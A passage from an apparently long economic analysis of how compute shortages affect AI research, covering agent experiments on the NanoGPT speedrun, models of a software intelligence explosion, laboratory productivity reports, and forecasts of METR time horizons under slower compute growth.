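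METR then started agents from record 78, a run of 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and GPU time. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed human cost. If a 1% speedup costs a human $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

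Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. The human contestants used far less compute, spending $3,000 to $4,000 each on it over all their records. The records METR asked about took an average of 24 hours of work, worth $3,600. Compute was therefore about 4% to 12% of the humans' total cost. If chips became 25% more expensive, the agents' research would cost 18% to 23% more and the humans' would cost 1% to 3% more.

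Neither share can be used as an output elasticity, because neither group was minimising costs. The contestants worked for free and limited how much of their own money they spent. The agents had constant access to four nodes of eight H100s, and METR thinks they ran more experiments than they needed. One contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", so METR left compute out of its estimate of human costs.

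The agents seem to have run short of ideas too. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly new combinations of a few settings. The speedrun's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted the changes behind roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. METR expects that a more economical setup would not change the horizon or the largest speed-up by much. If so, cheaper compute would have made these experiments cost less but would not have improved the agents' research much.

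METR gave its earlier agents one node and its later ones four, but the later agents also got tools for running experiments in parallel, so METR could not separate the effects of the two changes. The later agents spent their inference budget about twice as fast, because they waited less, and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments. Older tests such as RE-Bench and PaperBench also plot the progress of agents and humans against cost, but they leave out the cost of experiments.

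The speedrun resembles frontier research in some ways. Contestants invented the Muon optimiser for it, and Muon is now widely used to train large models. But a speedrun experiment takes under two minutes, so a few hundred dollars pays for many of them. METR notes that researchers may have to spend millions of dollars on training to learn how well a pretraining algorithm works on a frontier model, and in that kind of research they are far more likely to run out of compute before they run out of ideas.

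### What a randomised test would need

The most direct test would be to assign compute budgets at random, as Ho and Whitfill proposed. No leading AI company has published the results of such a trial. The trial would need to vary compute and labour separately to show whether extra people or agents make up for a shortage of compute. A simple design has four groups of teams, one for each combination of normal or reduced compute and normal or increased labour. If extra labour helps teams with reduced compute much less than it helps the others, compute and labour are complements.

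Sample size is a serious obstacle to measuring this elasticity by experiment. If half the teams lose half their compute, an elasticity of 0.43 predicts that those teams will work at 74% of normal speed, and an elasticity of 0.67 predicts 63%. If two thirds of teams normally fall within a factor of 1.65 of the typical team's output, an experiment would need about 140 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of telling the two elasticities apart at the usual 5% significance level. A tenfold cut would require about 13 teams in each group, because the predicted speeds are further apart, at 37% and 21% of normal. A company is unlikely to want to cut many teams' compute that much, though it could rotate the cut so that each team serves as its own comparison.

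Teams would also have to keep to their budgets, but colleagues lend each other chips and share results. Teams with less compute would benefit from the others' discoveries, so the trial would understate the harm from a company-wide shortage. Managers could limit this by assigning budgets to whole departments, but that would leave fewer groups to compare.

Agents would be much cheaper subjects. Ten runs in each of the four groups, at METR's maximum budget, would cost at most $400,000. By METR's criteria, the task needs a clear measure of success, steady past progress and some record of what people have achieved on it. The agents must also not have seen later solutions. When METR started agents from a record set in 2024, they had seen later solutions, and one recalled later records by name. For the results to apply to a frontier laboratory, some ideas would also have to fail at larger scale,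 so that agents with little compute had to choose between checking an idea properly and trying another one.

A month-long trial would be a better guide to the effects of a sudden interruption in supply. A year-long trial would give teams time to change their methods, so it would be a better guide to the effects of export controls that last for years.

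## What changes when AI systems do the research?

Most estimates of how research responds to compute assume that a laboratory keeps its researchers when it loses chips. That assumption fails when AI systems do the research, because they run on chips too, and a shortage cuts both experiments and labour. But better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, which can then improve the algorithms further. If this feedback were strong enough, research could keep speeding up with no new hardware. Most current estimates put the feedback below that strength, but how far below depends on figures AI companies don't publish.

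### Labour that runs on chips

If compute has an output elasticity of 0.67 and σ is 1, a laboratory with human researchers that loses half its compute keeps 63% of its research effort. A laboratory whose researchers are all AI systems keeps only 50% if it halves the chips for both agents and experiments, because its research labour also halves. A laboratory where people and AI systems each do half the research labour keeps 57%.

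The figure of 0.50 doesn't depend on σ, because halving both inputs halves research effort whether they are complements or substitutes. With σ at 1, a laboratory of human researchers could make up for a halving of compute by employing four times as many people, but an automated one can add researchers only by taking chips from experiments. If it had already divided its chips well, with about two for experiments to every one for agents on these numbers, moving them would slow it down further.

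Better algorithms ease the compute shortage. If each AI researcher needs ten chips, a laboratory with 100,000 chips for agents can run 10,000 AI researchers. An algorithm that runs the same model on half the compute raises that number to 20,000. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, compare such gains to having more chips. They estimate that inference efficiency improves about threefold a year for models with downloadable weights, and they consider this estimate conservative.

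At that rate, efficiency doubles in less than eight months. A laboratory that lost half the chips it uses to run AI researchers would be running as many of them as before within eight months, but only half as many as if it had kept the chips. It would get the full efficiency gain only if it kept using models of the same quality. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced systems may need much more compute, and that competition may force laboratories to use them.

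### Conditions for a software intelligence explosion

Whitfill and Wu worked out when this feedback would sustain itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They add AI researchers to the idea production function by writing labour as

L = H + A·K_inf/c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute that runs AI researchers, and A is algorithmic efficiency. When A is 1, one AI researcher needs an amount of compute c. If the numbers of people and chips are fixed, only A can grow. A software intelligence explosion then happens if A grows explosively, and the condition for that depends on σ.

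| σ | Condition | The same condition in terms of r, with compute's weight γ at 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | no value of r is enough while φ is below 1 |
| Equal to 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | r > 3 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |

When σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experimental compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. Progress can then keep accelerating only if φ is above 1, meaning past discoveries make new ones so much easier that progress would explode even with a constant human staff. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. When σ is 1, research effort has no such limit, but each doubling of AI labour raises it by only 26%. When σ is above 1, AI labour eventually does nearly all the work, and the condition for sustained acceleration no longer depends on compute's weight.

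Ho and Whitfill's r of 0.95 for OpenAI fails all three tests. An r of 2, which would follow if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, passes only the last. Davidson's preferred range for σ, 0.83 to 1, covers the first two rows. These conditions describe the long run, though, and a laboratory far below its ceiling could still speed up a great deal before reaching it.

The table also assumes that better algorithms multiply AI researchers but not experiments. If they multiply both, research effort doubles whenever A doubles, whatever σ is, and the condition in every row becomes φ + λ > 1. So σ matters much less if Davidson is right that a more efficient algorithm lets a laboratory run more useful experiments, but it matters as much as before if only near-frontier experiments are useful.

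### Leaving out the ceiling

The constant-elasticity function describes how compute and labour combine at one moment. The prospect of an explosion depends on how accumulated discoveries change the productivity of both over time. To study that with constant compute, one can drop the ceiling and write

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·[(A^a·K)^γ·(A^b·L)^(1−γ)]^λ

Here *a* measures how strongly improvements in algorithms increase the value of experimental compute, and *b* measures how strongly they increase the output of AI researchers running on a fixed set of chips. If *b* is 1, doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers. *b* could exceed 1, because better algorithms can make each AI researcher more capable as well as reduce the compute needed to run it. Progress accelerates if r·[γa + (1−γ)b] is above 1.

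With r at 0.95 and γ at 0.67, *b* has to exceed 3.2 if better algorithms don't make experiments more valuable, but only about 1.2 if each doubling of efficiency also doubles the value of experiments. With r at 2, the threshold falls to 1.5 in the first case, and any *b* is enough in the second. Nobody has measured *b*, and no other field offers a close comparison, since a discovery in agriculture doesn't make agricultural scientists smarter.

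Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) shows how much depends on this guess. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden model a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute stays constant. They set σ at 1 and estimate the returns to AI labour alone at 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. That estimate starts from evidence on the growth of research inputs, then adjusts for compute bottlenecks and for AI researchers becoming smarter. Calculating the same quantity from OpenAI's budget gives about 0.3.

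In their model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p·(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where r is now the return to AI labour alone and p measures how much parallel work contributes. If p is 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last when r is 1.2, and 37% more when r is 0.4. Returns also decline as software approaches its physical limits, which they estimate are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

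From these inputs, Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers. The wide range for the returns includes values on both sides of 1, the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown, so their model can't determine which will happen.

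### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) avoid choosing a function for research effort. They need only three elasticities, and progress sustains itself if the product of the three exceeds 1:

- **The returns to research, r.** They estimate this at about 1.
- **The response of research effort to AI capability.** This is the percentage by which research effort rises when models become more capable. They found almost no direct evidence for it.
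- **The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.** They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that each point on the index is an equal proportional step. The elasticity is then about 6.5, and doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The missing second number, the increase in research effort for each point on the index, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Gaining a point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1 and the improved model raises research effort by 15%, algorithmic efficiency rises by another 15%, which adds another point. If the model raises research effort by less, each round adds less than the one before. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

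Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the present figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code. The two models are 16 points apart. The estimate assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold gain at the end, which is the gain Anthropic staff reported in a survey. That works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

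The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes only tasks that people do, and research needs compute for experiments too. If labour's elasticity is a third, as OpenAI's budget suggests, four times the labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

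The threshold is no more certain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the 9% is above it and the 3% is still below. Counting growth in research inference would raise the threshold, because research effort would then grow faster and r would be lower. The estimate of r would also be less reliable if the feedback became strong, because Cunningham and colleagues don't expect growth to stay steady in that case. Their figure of 6.5 comes from the effect of training compute, so it applies to better algorithms only if those work equally well at every scale.

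A second way to estimate the missing number is to use the share of research spending that goes to inference. Earlier estimates of how developers can trade training compute against inference imply that one point on the index is worth 15% to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying that percentage by inference's share of spending gives the gain in research effort. To reach the threshold, inference would have to account for about half of all research spending if a point is worth 30%, and all of it if a point is worth 15%. These estimates date from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks, but they suggest that a company spending a few per cent of its research budget on agents is far from an explosion.

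The feedback from better models to research increases a laboratory's losses from a compute shortage, even when it is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose that running fewer experiments would by itself leave algorithmic efficiency 12% lower in the long run. Less efficient algorithms produce weaker models, which contribute less research, which lowers efficiency further. If all three elasticities stay constant and training compute is unchanged, the final loss is 15% when a point on the index is equivalent to 3% more research effort, and 26% when it is equivalent to 9% more.

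### Uneven progress

AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary steps, where agents improve only one. If each step uses half the compute, cutting one step's use to zero doubles overall efficiency, and any further gain must come from the other step. They call this a growth spurt. It is most likely in work where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing code run faster, and less likely in the design of new architectures.

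METR's experiments with agents on the NanoGPT speedrun fit this pattern, since the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Cunningham and colleagues infer that more inference compute currently adds little to this kind of research once agents have found the easy improvements. That would also limit the harm from a shortage of chips for running agents, because the agents lost would be those that contributed the least. But the speedrun is a small problem that people have already worked on heavily, and a laboratory has many more places to look for improvements.

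### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli (October 2026) splits AI progress into two parts that the other models combine. Efficiency is how much research an AI system does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. An explosion on fixed compute requires both to improve fast enough.

If AI systems become more efficient but not more capable, the automated tasks come to take almost no compute, and the tasks that need people limit total research. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks lets a laboratory do at most about 6 times as much research as its human staff could do alone. Automating nine tenths of tasks raises that limit to about 370 times. If AI systems become more capable but not more efficient, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and total research can't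 exceed the labour that people and chips supply together.

In the model, research also depends more on chips as automation increases. Suppose agents supply ten times as much labour as the human researchers. If AI can do half the tasks, halving the compute that runs agents lowers research output by 14%, because people are the main constraint. If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, the same cut lowers output by 45%.

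Tadepalli estimated capability growth from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. He calculated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He also pooled four estimates of efficiency growth to get a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold for research staff.

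| | Return to research (must exceed 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Efficiency is the more likely obstacle. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, the capability and efficiency conditions both held in 49%, and only the capability condition held in 37%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the input ranges only span the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

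One of his four efficiency estimates is the part of Gundlach's algorithmic gains that doesn't depend on scale, a factor of only 2.6 over 11 years. If progress on fixed compute were that slow, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion. His preferred estimate is 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions. This source directly measures inference, which determines the number of AI researchers, but it covers less than two years.

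His model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it can't account for a shortage of that compute, which biases the 49% figure upward. The model also treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person as only a cheaper way of doing a task people can already do, which biases the figure downward.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI says the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months, which is the clearest sign that managers value AI labour. If a company splits its budget in the best way, inference's share of spending approximates how much its research depends on inference. On that assumption, halving the compute for agents would reduce OpenAI's research effort by about 3% if the share is now 5%, and by 29% if it is 50%. But OpenAI has probably not settled on the best split yet, because its budget is changing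 so fast.

OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The increase over the year coincided with wider adoption of its coding agent, Codex, but the company's compute also grew a great deal, and it doesn't report how large the experiments were. Over the previous six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects compute to limit progress more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

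Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Respondents had to imagine working without AI, and developers tend to overestimate how much it helps them.

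Even a true fourfold gain in labour would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.71, or 1.6-fold if σ is 1. Anthropic has already found that when coding got faster, human code review became the bottleneck. If AI systems ever did all the research, Anthropic expects that compute and the discovery of more efficient algorithms would determine how fast it went.

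In one Anthropic project, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People designed the scoring system. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. That is $22 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that METR assumed for people. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so the low cost may apply only to the part of the research that needs little compute.

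Anthropic's choice of problems also affects its evidence on models' judgment. It asked models to propose the next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

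Estimates differ on how much these gains speed up overall AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain the company observes, or about 40-fold if that gain is fourfold. The essay itself estimates that making every researcher work about five times as fast would be enough, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around eight times.

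The disagreement is about the elasticity of research to labour. If better algorithms account for half of AI progress, doubling overall progress requires tripling algorithmic progress. Anthropic's estimate that this takes 40 times the labour implies an elasticity of 0.30, close to the third that OpenAI's budget suggests. Redwood Research's estimate of five times the labour implies 0.68. Part of the gap could reflect a real difference between speeding researchers up and adding more of them, since one faster researcher may be worth more than several slower ones who duplicate some of each other's work. If compute accounts for the rest of research effort, a laboratory that loses half its experimental compute and keeps its labour would retain 62% of its effort on Anthropic's estimate and 80% on Redwood Research's.

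## How much later do AI capabilities arrive if compute falls short?

A shortage that slows the growth of a laboratory's compute for years can delay AI capabilities much more than one that reduces its compute once. If compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year, losing half of it once delays later capabilities by at most seven months. Halving the growth rate doubles the wait for each later capability, for example from four years to eight.

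### One-off cuts and slower growth

After a one-off cut, compute grows as fast as before but from a lower level. If the cut leaves a fraction s of the compute, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the laboratory reaches any given amount of compute later by

D = ln(1/s) / ln g

years. With s at 0.5 and g at 3.3, D is 0.58 years, or seven months, which is also how long compute takes to double. Losing a fifth of the compute costs a little over two months, and losing nine tenths costs 23 months. The same cut does more harm when compute is growing slowly. At twofold growth a year, a halving costs a full year.

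Halving the growth rate means compute takes two years to grow as much as it otherwise would in one, so it rises 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The table shows when a milestone arrives if capability follows compute exactly.

| Arrival without a shock | One-off halving | Growth rate halved for good | Growth rate halved for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 months | 12 months | 12 months |
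| 1 year | 1 year 7 months | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 years | 2 years 7 months | 4 years | 3 years |
| 5 years | 5 years 7 months | 10 years | 6 years |

A temporary slowdown in compute growth eventually has the same effect as a one-off cut. After two years at half the normal growth rate, the laboratory has 30% of the compute it would have had, and it stays one year behind once growth returns to normal.

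A seven-month delay in compute delays capabilities by at most seven months if the laboratory keeps its researchers. Seven months after any date, the laboratory has the compute it would otherwise have had on that date. It has also hired more staff and had seven more months to improve its algorithms, so it must be at least as capable as it would have been on that date. This holds for any σ and any returns to research, even if some algorithms help only at large scale. It assumes that compute returns to its old growth rate and that extra people and discoveries do no harm.

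The extra researchers shorten the delay only slightly. With OpenAI's compute share of 0.67, an r of 0.95 and staff growing 2.3-fold a year, halving compute lowers effective compute 3.1-fold in the long run. Effective compute normally grows about 9-fold a year on these numbers, so making up the loss takes 6.1 months instead of seven. If the shock also shrinks the staff, for instance because investors withdraw, the delay can exceed seven months.

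### Why compute and time horizons might grow in proportion

The table's column for permanently slower growth depends on the relationship between compute and capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived a rule that the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

METR measures an AI agent's time horizon by timing people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fitting a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

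Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^φ·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation is the usual one for idea production, except that experimental compute is the only input. With no researchers in it, human or artificial, better AI can't speed up research and a software intelligence explosion can't happen. The proportional rule follows in five steps:

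1. The growth rate of the horizon equals η times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Here η is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.
2. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as experimental compute, where r is the returns to research.
3. If training and experiments take fixed shares of R&D compute, both grow at its rate. The growth rate of the horizon is then η·(1+r) times the growth rate of R&D compute.
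4. The horizon and R&D compute each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025. Since r is constant by assumption, η must have been constant too, which is possible only if F is a power law, Y ∝ (A·C)^η.
5. If η stays constant after 2025, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Two series that each grow steadily are always proportional, however they are related. Erdil and colleagues ran into this problem with American productivity data. OpenAI's staff also grew over these years, so a model with staff as the only input would have passed the same check. The claim that slower compute growth would slow the horizon's growth therefore comes from the second equation, not from the two trends.

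The rule also describes a steady state. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the time algorithmic progress takes to adjust to a new rate of compute growth because, they say, the half-life of that adjustment is only months. Near the steady state, the half-life is ln 2/(λ·ln g) years, where g is the factor by which compute grows each year. If λ is 1, that is seven months when compute grows 3.3-fold a year, but 14 months once the growth rate has halved. At the halved rate, the λ of 0.39 from computer chess would make it about three years. During the adjustment, algorithms would improve faster than the rule implies, so the first milestones would be delayed less.

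### Testing the power law on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the other horizons from other benchmarks.

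Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the constants left (an R² of 0.906). The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which gave the largest model too little text for its size. They then used the Chinchilla formula to work out the least compute that could have reached each model's loss. When they used that figure in place of the actual compute, R² rose to 0.949.

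The adjusted slope gives an η of about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. With an r of 0.95, the horizon should grow 0.89 times as fast as compute. OpenAI's horizon and compute actually grew at nearly the same rate, a ratio close to 1. This agreement is encouraging because the two ratios come from separate data, the first from open models and the second from OpenAI's budget.

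Whitfill and colleagues do not treat the fit as decisive. It covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and other models of progress could also have a constant η. They also used the fit to estimate algorithmic progress, by subtracting the growth of training compute from the growth of effective compute implied by the horizon. Their estimate of 3.5-fold a year is close to the older one of about threefold, but its 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

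### The forecasts

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that longer lead times would slow compute growth. A larger data centre takes longer to plan, build and connect to power, so a company has to commit the money earlier. Suppose each tenfold increase in scale adds a year to the time between decision and opening. At 3.3-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes 1.9 years. The extra year would raise that to 2.9 years and slow growth to 2.2-fold a year. On the proportional rule, the horizon would then double every 10 or 11 months instead of every seven.

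Power is another limit, though perhaps not an early one. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and others at Epoch AI identified electricity, chip manufacturing, data and latency as the main constraints on training runs, but they still expected runs of 2×10^29 operations to be feasible by 2030.

Money may run short before power does. If OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026 tripled every year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029.

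Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They built the historical series from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, converting dollars into operations. They assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would grow at the same rate as in the projection's last year. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

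AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years late. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of its growth to one month happens after the slowdown begins. Longer horizons are delayed more for the same reason, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives only about two years late.

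Whitfill and colleagues also ran a variant of the forecast in which η falls as compute rises, to account for the levelling-off. This variant fitted the two families slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and delayed the one-week milestone by seven years instead of two. The delay is longer because each further doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, so more of the required growth falls in the slow years. The researchers conclude that their main forecast underestimates the delays if returns to compute diminish and overestimates them if returns increase.

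### Putting researchers back

The rule leaves out researchers, whose numbers might keep growing even if compute growth slows. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues model research effort as E^(1−α)·L^α, where L is the number of researchers. With L growing 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving the growth rate of compute lowers the growth rate of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

In that formula, α is the exponent on labour, and they set it to 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill. But 0.67 was Ho and Whitfill's estimate for compute, so labour's exponent should be 0.33. The appendix doesn't state the rate of compute growth behind the 45%. The table below uses compute growth of 3.3-fold a year and r = 0.95.

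| Exponent on labour | Fall in horizon growth if staff grow 1.6-fold a year | Fall if staff grow 2.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67, as in the appendix | 42% | 37% |
| 0.33, as Ho and Whitfill estimated | 46% | 44% |

Correcting the exponent gives compute more weight in research, which brings the result closer to 50%. The mistake therefore doesn't weaken the forecast. With an exponent of 0.67 on labour, compute would have to grow almost eightfold a year to produce the published figure of 45%.

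The appendix assumes a σ of 1. If σ is lower, researchers become less useful as compute falls behind, and the loss moves closer to 50%. If σ is 2.58, as Whitfill and Wu estimated by counting operations, growing staff would make up for more of the loss.

When AI systems help do AI research, their progress feeds back into further progress. If this feedback is constant and too weak to sustain itself, it multiplies the growth that compute produces by a fixed factor, so halving compute growth still halves horizon growth if human staff matter little. This no longer holds if the feedback strengthens over time, because horizon growth can then speed up while compute growth slows.

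Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a November METR study that may be relevant to this question. The study suggested that AI could be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but the published version is heavily redacted, so the evidence is hard to judge.

### Moving compute into final training runs

Step 3 of the derivation assumes that compute for final training runs and compute for experiments grow at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues show that this step introduces no error if they do, or if experimental compute's share of the total equals r times training compute's share. They find both conditions plausible, but OpenAI's 2024 budget was far from meeting the second, because final training runs took only about a tenth of R&D compute.

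A laboratory with that budget can protect its final runs from a slowdown. Suppose its total compute grows 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, but it keeps enlarging its final runs 3.3-fold a year. After two years, those runs take 33% of its R&D compute. Compared with keeping the split between final runs and experiments fixed, training compute is 3.3 times larger and experiments have about three quarters as much compute. Even after the full loss from fewer experiments, effective compute is 2.5 times larger and, with η at 0.454, the time horizon is about 50% longer.

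The laboratory can't protect its final runs for long, because after four years at these rates they would need more compute than it has. Protecting them therefore makes a slowdown milder at first but doesn't change the long-run rate. OpenAI's compute split is from 2024, before research agents used a noticeable share.

### Faster growth since 2024

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks and found faster growth in recent years.

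| Models included | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 131-day doubling time has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate, which is based on fewer models. The choice of tasks also matters, since the old task set gave doubling times of 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

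AI progress stayed fast in 2026. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks of about a working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

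The proportional rule could hold with its old constant only if compute growth had sped up as much as horizon growth did. OpenAI's spending on compute grew 3.7-fold a year after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's grew about 4.2-fold a year between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, counting compute for customers. If each dollar bought 40% more operations every year, their compute grew about fivefold and sixfold a year, respectively. That is not far from the 6.9-fold growth in horizons since 2023, but well short of 10-fold or 17-fold.

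The comparison for 2026 alone looks similar. OpenAI's budget roughly tripled, which would buy about 4.2 times as much compute on the same assumption. The longest horizon rose about eightfold, from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 40, though the two were measured on different sets of tasks. In logarithms, the horizon grew about 45% faster than compute.

Part of the speed-up may come from the scale used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data without assuming that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

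METR estimates a time horizon of under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so models crossed this easy stretch in the years when growth seemed to accelerate. A power law fitted across that stretch will give too high an η for later years. But the stretch can't explain progress after 2025. The horizon was about two hours for OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its results in April 2025, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, added ten months later, which is a doubling every four months.

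That comparison is imprecise too, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end implies a doubling time of seven months and the high end two months. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who failed the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have recruited stronger people for harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time.

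Reinforcement learning may account for some of the rest. Developers began to scale it up from a small base around 2024, so its compute could grow much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large share of the total, it can grow no faster than the total. If this explanation is right, the horizon's growth would then fall back towards the proportional rule, and slower compute growth would again cause delays.

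### Which milestones a slowdown would still delay

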